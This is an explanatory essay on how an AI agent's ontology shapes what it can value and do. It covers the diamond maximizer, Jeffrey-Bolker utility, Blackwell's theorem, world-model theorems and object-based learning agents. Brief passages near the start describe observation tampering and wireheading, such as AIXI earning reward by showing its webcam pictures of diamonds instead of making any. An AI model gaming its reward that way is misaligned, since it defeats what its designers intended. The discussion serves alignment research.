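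Hibbard proved that one simple agent would not tamper with its observations. Its environment has three on-off variables that follow a regular cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can work out the third variable from the two it sees. If it overwrites its observations, its guesses become less accurate over time, and a blind guess has an expected utility of 0.5.

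The example is favourable because the agent's utility comes from guessing correctly. An agent that wants some dogs to be well fed has a reason to look at them only if what it sees could change what it does. But it also has no reason to fake what it sees, because faking it would not raise its estimate of how well fed they are. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing.

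The model also has to be right about the things that matter. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a later note, gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

A harder problem is that the agent doesn't yet have its model when its designer writes the utility function. A designer who wants John Smith to be healthy can't know which part of the model will represent him. Hibbard suggests that she supply a specification, such as a name, an address and some photographs, for the agent to match with something in its model. The specification may match nothing, or several things. This approach can work only if she already knows something about the environment, and Hibbard thinks that designers of agents for the physical world usually will.

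### Atoms

John Smith's health is hard to define, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from defining it and how much from finding him in the model. Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, separates the two by using a goal that seems easy to define. A programmer wants an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The agent's utility is, roughly, the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

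The goal of making diamonds can be stated in a sentence or two about atoms, but it is not obvious how to give that goal to AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and the programmer knows how to interpret only their inputs and outputs. One of the programs may contain a detailed model of every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in it. If the programmer instead rewards AIXI when its webcam shows diamonds, AIXI can get the reward without making any, by holding pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

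Suppose she instead allows only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, so that she can count the diamonds in each. Our universe also contains nuclei and quantum effects, which these hypotheses don't represent directly. The simplest remaining explanation for the agent's observations might be that a giant computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

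We could describe this agent as unable to believe in diamonds made of anything more basic than atoms, or as believing in them but not caring about them. According to Arbital, an agent that gives the real physics some probability but assigns equal utility to every outcome under it would behave the same as one that gives it no probability.

One proposed remedy is to restrict the agent to causal models, in which the programmer can at least refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This could fail if the best causal model only simulates some other program. A commenter on the article argued that the difficulty arises only from the choice of example, because programmers are tempted to define diamonds by hand. If an agent learned from experience what a word refers to, it could presumably use the same process to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. That is plausible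 for words that people keep using in the same way, but it assumes that the agent's goal depends on what people mean by the word.

A realistic agent would also need more than one level of description, such as wings for designing an aeroplane and atoms for doing chemistry. According to Arbital, no one has an accepted way to do probability theory with descriptions at multiple levels. So an agent might lose track of diamonds long before it discovers new physics, because it finds a more efficient way to represent them.

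### Reductive utility

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against *reductive utility*, the view that every value is ultimately about how basic stuff is arranged. On this view, a rational agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns a number to each one. The view also requires this function to be computable, a requirement Demski disputes on separate grounds.

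If two worlds can't differ in welfare without differing in some physical detail, a complete physical description distinguishes any two worlds that differ in welfare, so a utility function about welfare can be defined over such descriptions. But the function itself must then identify welfare from the arrangement of particles. Demski points out that if the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty and consciousness, its utility function must contain a beauty detector and a consciousness detector.

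People valued paperclips and one another's welfare before they knew about quarks, and most still couldn't say which arrangements of quarks are paperclips. Reductive utility assumes that an agent has *beliefs* about complete physical configurations, and someone who has never heard of quarks presumably has none. This objection applies even if the theory is meant to describe what a person's preferences amount to rather than what she thinks about. Demski would rather start from what the agent can think about, which puts tables and quarks in the same category because the agent infers both from its experience.

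Even a complete physical description of the universe may leave out something that a preference depends on. Suppose two people with identical bodies and memories wake up in identical rooms. Each knows that one of them will have a headache tomorrow and hopes it will be the other. The description specifies what happens in each room, but neither person can use it to work out which room they are in. Demski allows a reductionist to add beliefs about one's own location to the physical facts. If someone cares about where she is, her utility function must also refer to her location.

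### Objects

A vocabulary of objects can express in a few words that a drawer contains fifty paperclips, which might take a book to express in a vocabulary of atoms. But a vocabulary of objects cannot express a preference between objects it treats as alike, such as diamonds made of different carbon isotopes. Things that don't come in pieces, such as warmth, are also hard to express in it.

Even paperclips are difficult to count if an agent wants as many as possible. Suppose any bent wire that can hold two sheets of paper together counts as a paperclip, and the agent has a kilogram of steel. It could make 1,000 one-gram clips or 10,000 clips of a tenth of a gram, and it will make them as small as the rule allows. Under a rule based on total weight, a single enormous clip is just as good as many small ones. Office workers rarely need to choose between these rules because the clips they buy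 are all about the same size.

The identity of an object over time causes similar trouble. Suppose a woman wants to keep her grandmother's clock. Over forty years a repairer replaces the hands, the spring, the gears and finally the case, and then assembles the old parts into a second clock. Does she want the clock that has stayed on her shelf, or the one her grandmother touched? Philosophers call this puzzle the ship of Theseus. Her wish was clear while there was only one clock, because she didn't need to distinguish between the two. Now she does, and she can't work out which she prefers by learning the position of every atom.

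An agent can prefer an original to an exact copy only if its model records where each came from. Suppose a museum owns a painting and a forgery that matches it atom for atom. If the director's model records only the present properties of things, it does not distinguish a world in which the original is on the wall from one in which the forgery is, so she cannot prefer one to the other.

A librarian who wants more books likewise needs to know whether ten copies of *Emma* are ten books or one. Philosophers call the novel a type and the copies its tokens. If the librarian's ontology contained only tokens, and no way to mark two of them as the same novel, she couldn't express a wish for variety and might fill the shelves with *Emma* if it were the cheapest book available.

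These puzzles show that the rules for counting and re-identifying objects are partly choices about what to value. They don't show that preferences about objects are confused, since most objects are never copied or rebuilt from scratch. Arbital illustrates the choice with diamonds. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count, and the chemistry doesn't determine the answer.

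### Agents

Some values require concepts of belief and desire. Suppose a woman hands a man her purse. It is a gift if she wants him to have it, a robbery if she is afraid of what he will do otherwise, and a misunderstanding if she thinks he is the cloakroom attendant. The purse moves the same way each time. An agent that models only people's bodies and possessions can't tell the three cases apart, so it can't care about consent. A complete model of the atoms in her brain would distinguish them, but a rule for recognising consent from those atoms would be extraordinarily long.

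Honesty also depends on beliefs. A man who says a bridge is safe when it isn't may be honest but mistaken. An agent with no model of other minds could follow a rule of saying only what matches its own model of the world. This is a decent proxy for honesty, but it permits misleading truths. Suppose you saw your brother five minutes ago. If someone asks where he is and you reply that you saw him at church last week, you may be telling the truth and still deceiving her. To avoid deceiving people in general, an agent has to consider what its words will lead them to believe.

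What an agent must represent to value another's welfare depends on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, the agent must represent wants. If it is pleasure, the agent must represent feelings, though perhaps not beliefs. And if health is part of welfare, a farmer can want some of what is good for his cows without any theory of their minds.

Whether an agent with no model of other minds can be altruistic depends on what "altruistic" means. Biologists classify behaviour as altruistic by its effects on reproduction, whatever the motive. But if the word means wanting another to do well for her own sake, an agent that represents nothing about how she is doing can only behave as if it were altruistic. A reed warbler feeds whatever gapes in its nest, even a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's own eggs. Caring about a chick leads to different behaviour from responding to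 its gaping when the usual signs of welfare are misleading. If the chick gapes because it is ill, an agent that responds only to gaping will keep feeding it, but an agent that cares about the chick has a reason to find out what is wrong.

An agent can be altruistic without a full theory of mind. If it models a person's contentment as a single hidden quantity, it can want that quantity to be high. It could be kind in a limited way, but if someone's lie had kept her content, it wouldn't understand why she was upset to discover the lie. An agent could also give her money and let her choose what to do with it. It would then depend on her judgement about her own good, but it would still need some idea that her choices matter.

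Anyone who states goals in terms of agents also has to decide who counts as one. Arbital gives the example of the chimpanzee, which has a brain much like ours, pursues goals and shows empathy. But it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language (it can't nest phrases inside other phrases). Someone whose concept of a person covers only whole human minds has no rule for such a case. Learning more about chimpanzee brains will help her describe the case, but she may still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees.

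### Preferences about propositions

An agent that cares about diamonds, clocks and consent seems to need all these vocabularies at once. Demski recommends a decision theory that allows this. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed it, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker provided its axioms. In this theory, probabilities and utilities both attach to propositions, and the propositions can be about quarks, paperclips or other people's wishes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the central rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then:

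U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The utility of a proposition is thus the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

In Broome's example, a refreshing swim with friends might lead to cramp. Suppose swimming and getting cramp has probability 0.05 and utility −10, and swimming without cramp has probability 0.45 and utility 10. The swim then has a utility of (0.05 × −10 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 8.

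The −10 is itself an average. A swimmer with cramp might have, say, a 1% chance of drowning, which has a utility of −1,000, and otherwise get back to shore, which has a utility of 0. If she learns that there is a lifeguard who halves the risk of drowning, this change in her beliefs raises the utility of a swim with cramp to −5 and of the swim overall to 8.5, with no change in her tastes.

In Bolker's version, every proposition that could be true divides further in this way, so the agent never reaches a complete world. It needs neither a complete world nor Savage's division between uncertain prospects and final outcomes. Savage listed a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome, but its value depends on what might happen next, as Broome's example shows.

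Unlike other theories, this one also doesn't require the agent to rank strange gambles, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, when no coin can control the weather. Propositions keep their actual probabilities when they combine, so the theory can replace the independence axiom with a weaker one, *averaging*. Under averaging, if an agent prefers A to B, and they can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them.

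Preferences can still reflect probabilities. Suppose A and B both have a utility of 10, C has a utility of 0, and at most one of them can be true. If A and C each have a probability of 0.2 and B has a probability of 0.6, then "A or C" has a utility of 5 and "B or C" has a utility of 7.5. The agent is indifferent between A and B, but it prefers "B or C" to "A or C" because B is more probable than A. A further axiom, *impartiality*, requires this kind of comparison to give the same result on whether A and B are equally probable, whichever third proposition replaces C.

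This evidence has limits, because an agent's preferences in Jeffrey's theory do not generally determine a single probability function. The philosopher Isaac Levi also objected that the theory assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts, which he thought made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that such probabilities are meaningful and often needed in deliberation. Broome accepts that causal decision theorists, who evaluate acts by what they bring about, may have good objections to the theory as a guide to decisions. He thinks it still works as a theory of how good things are, which is the use that matters for what an agent can value.

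Demski favors this approach mainly because it lets an agent evaluate "there are fifty paperclips in the drawer" without first evaluating complete arrangements of particles. He finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

In a review of the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but thought Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the agent's propositions and how observations change their desirability, and include a proof that an agent built this way behaves well. She also denied that the framework is necessary. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the ontology problem and keeps a utility function, although it replaces ordinary expected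 values and restricts which values an agent can have.

The diamond example supports the first of Kosoy's criticisms. Suppose an agent gives "this ring contains a diamond" a utility of 10, and then learns that some diamonds contain carbon-14. Suppose also, unrealistically, that it thinks one diamond in a hundred does. If the old proposition keeps its utility, the averaging rule requires 0.99x + 0.01y = 10, where x is the utility of an ordinary diamond and y that of a carbon-14 diamond. The agent can satisfy this by valuing both at 10, or by valuing the ordinary diamond at 10.1 and the carbon-14 diamond at 0.1. The framework can express either preference but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

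## How an ontology affects what an agent can do

A finer ontology lets an agent have more values. It may also help the agent achieve the values it already has, depending on the resources that thinking and learning require. The simplest case ignores these requirements.

### Finer information when thinking is free

Suppose a farmer has to decide today whether to cut her hay. Cutting is worth 10 if tomorrow is dry and −6 if it rains, waiting is worth 0, and the chance of rain is 0.5. If she knows nothing more, she should cut, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

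If she has a barometer that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather, it points to "dry" half the time, and cutting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. The other half of the time it points to "rain", and waiting is better. Her expected utility rises to 3.4. If her son reads the barometer for her and misreports it a quarter of the time, his report is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and her expected utility is only 2.2.

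The son's report is a *garbling* of the barometer's reading, meaning one could produce it from the reading alone by adding random errors. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. A farmer who reads the barometer herself could always imitate her son's mistakes, so the reading can't be worth less to her than his report. The "only if" half, which is harder to prove, implies that if neither source is a garbling of the other, each is better for some decision.

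A coarse ontology garbles a finer one by merging its states, without any randomness. An agent with the finer ontology can always ignore the extra distinctions, so under Blackwell's assumptions having them never makes it worse off. But if one animal only counts its young and another only checks for the eldest, neither ontology garbles the other, and each animal will do better than the other at some tasks.

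Blackwell's result assumes that the agent has the right probabilities, maximises expected utility and can think without using time or resources. It holds on average, so even a good barometer will sometimes lead the farmer to waste a dry day. It also assumes that the agent acts alone. If an insurer finds out that the farmer can foresee rain, he may refuse to insure her against it, which could leave her worse off than if she had known less.

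An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from redescribing the same information in a better ontology. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that choose between options by first predicting each option's outcome. Such a prediction is a function of the system's inputs, so it can't lead to a better decision than the best one those inputs already support. An agent with unlimited computation and the right probabilities could therefore work from raw pixels without representing objects. Representing objects helps real agents because they have limited time to think and limited data to learn from.

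### Gliders and stances

John Conway's Game of Life runs on an endless grid of cells, each either on or off. In each new generation, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off.

In Conway's Game of Life, a five-cell pattern called the *glider* reappears every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. To predict where it will be after 1,000,000 generations, an agent that models only cells has to apply the rules a million times, which takes 25 million cell updates even if it tracks only a five-by-five patch around the glider. An agent that treats the glider as an object can divide the number of generations by four and place it 250,000 cells further along the diagonal.

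This shortcut works until the glider hits something. Two gliders that collide may vanish or leave a stationary block, depending on how they meet, and the rule about gliders isn't enough to predict which. The agent has to reason about the collision in terms of cells, or memorize the outcomes of common collisions. It also needs cells to describe a random scatter that contains no familiar objects. So the concept of a glider is most useful to an agent that can still think about cells when necessary.

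The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life in "Real Patterns" (1991) to explain what makes a pattern real. On his account, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every bit. A glider qualifies because its position, direction and stage in the four-step cycle are enough to work out every cell at every later generation, as long as it doesn't collide with anything.

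Gliders and other patterns can serve as the parts of a computer, and Dennett imagined one that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move in several ways. From the *physical stance*, she applies the rules to each cell, which is perfectly reliable but impractically slow. From the *design stance*, she assumes that each part works as designed, so that a memory register returns whatever the machine last stored in it. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the machine as an agent that knows the rules of chess and wants to win, and predicts that it will take an undefended queen. This is by far the quickest method, but it fails if the program has a bug.

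Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple description and accept many exceptions, while the other uses a longer description with fewer exceptions. He thought that both could do well with the description they chose, and that there need not be a fact about which pattern was the real one. If he was right, two agents with different needs and amounts of computation could reasonably use different ontologies for the same world.

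An ontology can also reduce the computation needed for planning by leaving out pointless actions. A robot that has 20 possible actions at each step and plans five steps ahead has 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences to consider. If it considers only the three actions worth trying at each step, it has 243. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used large language models to pick out *affordances*, which are actions likely to have their intended result in the current situation. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when the block is across the room. In tabletop robotics tasks, robots that planned only with affordances had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than robots that planned with a full model.

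An agent can fail if its ontology leaves out actions it needs. Khetarpal and colleagues also gave a simulated robot arm a perfect model of how blocks behave, asked it to stack three of them, and varied how accurately it identified affordances. When the affordances were wrong, the robot failed badly despite its perfect model, especially if it had little time to search. This is consistent with Blackwell, because the robot's coarser ontology helped only when searching took a lot of computation and the ontology kept the distinctions that mattered for the task.

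### The language of hypotheses

An ontology also affects what an agent learns from the same evidence. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour. An object is *grue* if it is green and somebody observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first seen in 2051.

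Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In our language, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose another language has basic words for "grue" and for "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition. Its speakers would have to define green as "grue if first observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. So we can't reject the grue hypothesis just for being complicated unless we can say why complexity in our language matters more than complexity in theirs.

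The same problem arises for Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which give higher initial probability to shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language. If "all emeralds are green" is 20 bits longer than "all emeralds are grue" in some language, the agent starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of grue. No emerald found before 2050 will change those odds, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

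An agent that only makes predictions will recover from a bad choice of language. For example, the first green emerald after 2050 refutes the grue hypothesis, which says that emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards. In general, translating a program into another language lengthens it by at most the length of the translator, so a bad choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

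An agent that acts may never recover from a bad prior, because its actions determine what evidence it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that some choices of language make AIXI behave very badly. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes several of these. With a *dogmatic prior*, AIXI follows whatever computable policy the prior's designer picked, as long as the future reward it expects from that policy doesn't fall too close to zero. For example, suppose the policy is to sit still, which earns 0.1 per step, and AIXI assigns probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that doing anything else will earn it nothing forever. Even if moving would otherwise earn the maximum of 1 per step, the expected reward for moving is only 0.001 per step. So AIXI sits still and never finds out that moving is safe.

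With an *indifference prior*, AIXI considers all actions equally good up to its planning horizon. The prior gives equal probability to every possible relabelling of the actions at each step. For every world in which pressing the left button at step 5 is good, there is an equally probable world in which pressing the right button is good instead. What AIXI learns at step 4 doesn't help it choose at step 5, because step 5 has its own relabelling. If the planning horizon were longer, this particular prior would no longer make AIXI indifferent. Another prior stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

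These priors were designed to be bad, and one based on an ordinary programming language is unlikely to be nearly as bad. But they show that an agent can represent every computable world and still fail to learn which one it is in. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, and bad priors are counterexamples. Adding exploration alleviates the problem. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true, so it will eventually try moving.

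Leike and Hutter found that the choice of language also affects a well-known measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. An environment's simplicity depends on the language, so the ranking of agents does too. A claim that one ontology makes agents more capable is therefore incomplete without the set of environments considered and the weight given to each.

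### What capable agents must encode

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They use "model" to mean a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule may assign the same action to all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an agent that does well enough across a wide enough range of tasks must have a model of its environment in the usual sense.

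In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. A causal model specifies which variables affect which, which lets us predict what would happen if somebody intervened on them. The agent in the theorem is told how the environment has changed, then makes a single decision. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She knows what the treatment is, but she can't experiment on the patients to learn how best to care for them.

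The proof infers an agent's probabilities from its decisions. Suppose a man carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Someone tells him that a machine will cause rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If he starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.375, he must be acting as if the natural chance of rain were 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the machine also forces the sky to be cloudy, his new switching point shows how much clouds raise the chance of rain. Repeating this for other variables recovers the whole causal structure behind the thing he cares about.

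For almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent decides optimally under every such change, its decisions are enough to recover a complete causal model of the variables that affect its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causes. Richens and Everitt tested this recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how the model's accuracy varied with how far the agent fell short of optimal.

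The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which holds for a weather forecaster but not for a robot moving around a factory. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this second assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment, whose full state it can see. A goal might be "reach the workshop, then pick up the drill", and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

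An agent's choice between goals can reveal its model of the world. Suppose a robot will try to open a stiff lock ten times, and first presses one of two buttons to set its goal. The left button sets the goal of opening the lock at most six times, and the right button sets the goal of opening it more than six times. If the lock opens with probability 0.7 on each try, the right button gives a 65% chance of success, so a good agent presses it. If we change "six" to "seven" in both goals, the right button gives only a 38% chance, so a good agent presses the left one. This switch shows that the agent acts as if the lock opens about seven times in ten, without anyone having to watch it try.

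If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate recovered in this way is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.05 for goals of depth 201. Agents that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must therefore encode more accurate models. But their estimates for rare events can still have large relative errors. For P = 0.01, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.01, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about twice the true probability.

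Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need to encode any model. Having only one goal also limits what an agent must encode. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single reward carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of that environment contains up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

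Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in an environment of that size, with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

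The theorem implies less about ontology than the paper's title suggests. It assumes a fixed list of states, which the agent sees in full. It shows that the agent's policy encodes how likely each state is to follow another, but not that the agent groups those states into objects or anything else, or that it uses a model to plan. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem as well as an agent with beliefs about its environment would.

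Several papers from 2026 weaken the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment. This version also requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals than the original did. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with a requirement that the agent do well on average.

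Nayebi's result about memory comes closest to a theorem about ontology. Suppose a guard is looking at a closed vault. If he saw somebody go in, the vault is occupied with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A guard who remembers what he saw can bet correctly 90% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, a guard whose memory merges them will be right only half the time, however he bets. So an agent that does well enough at such bets must remember which case it saw. This is a quantitative version of Blackwell's point that merging states can make decisions worse. Such theorems only show that a capable agent must draw the distinctions that affect how well it achieves its goals, so if no task ever depends on whether somebody is in the vault, the guard has no need to remember.

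Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is reliable everywhere. They consider agents whose choices are fixed by the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate δ below 1, it does worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The 2025 theorem still holds, because it requires good performance only up to a chosen depth. But an agent with one serious weakness may meet that requirement only for a δ so close to 1 that the theorem's error bound is useless.

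Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend on nothing else. For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, they can bound the error at about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the 2025 theorem. An agent can pass the test for one transition while having a completely wrong model of another. The procedure also checks the agent's estimate against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability. Khetarpal and colleagues also proved a result about partial models, that agents able to carry out a set of general-purpose intentions must have models covering the actions involved.

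Together, these theorems support the idea that capable agents encode the predictions their tasks require, but not the stronger idea that every capable agent must have a complete model of the world, let alone the same concepts as people.

### Experiments with built-in and learned ontologies

Theorems about what an agent must encode don't show how quickly it can learn. Some researchers have tried to speed up learning by giving agents an ontology of objects from the start. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes EMPA, an agent built to play video games. Its hypotheses were short programs describing kinds of objects and what happens when they touch, such as "the player dies on contact with red squares". EMPA revised these hypotheses by Bayesian inference, simulated possible plans, and deliberately touched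 objects whose effects it didn't yet know.

Across 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned within minutes of play, about as efficiently as people, while the deep reinforcement learning systems of the time needed far more experience. However, EMPA didn't have to find the objects in raw pixels, and the language of its hypotheses closely matched the one the researchers had used to write the games. The experiment therefore shows how much a fitting ontology can help an agent, but not how the agent might find one.

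*AXIOM* (Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and learns how each type moves and how objects affect one another. When its current model explains an event poorly, the agent can add a component, such as another type of object or another way of moving. So the designers build in the general idea of an object, and the agent learns which objects a game contains.

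The agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game, which is a few minutes of play. It learned from less experience than the competing deep learning systems, including one that learned its own model of the games. It used no neural networks and had at most about a tenth as many parameters as those systems. But the researchers designed the benchmark themselves, and its simple games consist of distinct coloured shapes that bounce, fall and collide. A game about smoke or crumpled cloth would be a harder test for this kind of ontology.

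An agent that learns without such an ontology may predict well and still miss the structure a person would consider important. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. In Newton's theory, planets follow their orbits because of a gravitational force that depends on mass and distance, and the researchers wanted to know if the model had learned anything like this force.

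They used what they call an *inductive bias probe*, which gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and tests how it extrapolates. If the model represents orbits in terms of forces, a few examples should be enough to teach it to predict the force on a planet. But the model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

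The model in this experiment predicted accurately without the expected ontology. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares the model to Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them. It notes that the failure persisted in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was still unclear. The model may not have learned forces because it only had to predict positions, and as the guard with the vault shows, an agent doesn't need distinctions that its tasks never test. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with a stronger bias towards the true structure did better on new tasks that relied on it, so the missing ontology did limit what the model could do.

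Models that learn for themselves can also fail when irrelevant details change. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested planning with learned world models, including on a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Small changes in features such as colour, shape or background sharply reduced most models' success rates. A model's prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to whether its plans succeeded. An agent whose ontology separated the block from its colour would presumably have handled a new colour better.

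Large language models have no built-in list of objects, and neither do the image models that now recognise objects best, which weakens the case for building objects in. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that this pattern has occurred repeatedly. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in their own understanding of the subject, which helped at first, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had gone further in 1991, arguing that an intelligent agent can do without explicit representations because it can sense the world directly instead of consulting an internal model of it.

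Sutton's argument against building in an ontology still allows an agent to learn one. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which researchers trained a GPT model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, although nobody had told it that there was a board. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even if the position could never have come up in training. Language models have a further advantage because the text they learn from already divides the world into tables, diamonds and people.

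Most of this evidence suggests that a built-in ontology helps an agent less the more data it has. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience benefits greatly from knowing in advance that the world contains objects, but one with billions of examples can learn useful distinctions for itself and may be better off without a designer's mistaken ones. The orbit model suggests, however, that more data of the same kind won't necessarily teach an agent a distinction that makes no difference to its training task.

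### Whether ontologies converge

If capable agents all ended up with the same ontology, they could express the same values, whether or not they shared them. The theorems about required world models give some reason to expect a shared ontology. Nayebi proved that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither draws any distinction that the tests don't require, then their memories are the same except for how the states are labelled. These conditions are strict, since agents with different goals face different tests and real agents draw many distinctions they don't need.

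In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions under which two agents can translate between their ontologies. The agents make the same predictions about what they observe, but may explain it by different latent variables. A latent variable is *natural* if it accounts for all the correlation between different parts of what the agents observe and can be worked out from any one part alone.

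Suppose two people each watch a different thousand flips of the same bent coin. Each can work out the coin's bias to within a few percentage points from their own flips, and once they know the bias, one person's flips don't help predict the other's. These two properties make the bias approximately a natural latent. Any agent that predicts the flips equally well, and has variables that account for the correlation between the two sets, must be able to work out the bias from those variables. They therefore give the agent a translation of "bias", even if it has no word for it.

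Other hidden quantities don't translate. Suppose a greenhouse is hot half the time, and two sensors each independently report whether it is hot, with probability 0.8 of being correct. The sensors agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One agent explains the agreement by the temperature. Another supposes that the second sensor copies the first 68% of the time and reports the opposite otherwise. Both agents make the same predictions about the two sensors, but the second has nothing that corresponds to temperature. Temperature is not a natural latent here, because a single unreliable sensor doesn't determine it. With a thousand such sensors it would be, because any large group of them would reveal it.

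Wentworth and Lorell proved that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. They also give an informal reason to expect real agents to use natural latents. A natural latent contains no more than an agent needs to predict one part of the world from another, so an agent with limited memory would tend to use it. This is plausible for coins, gases and perhaps species of animal. It is not yet known how many of the things people care about are natural latents, and an agent that predicts less accurately than another may lack some of them.

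In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. On this hypothesis, pictures and text both reflect the same world, so a good enough model of either will come to represent that world. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are like shadows of a more fundamental reality.

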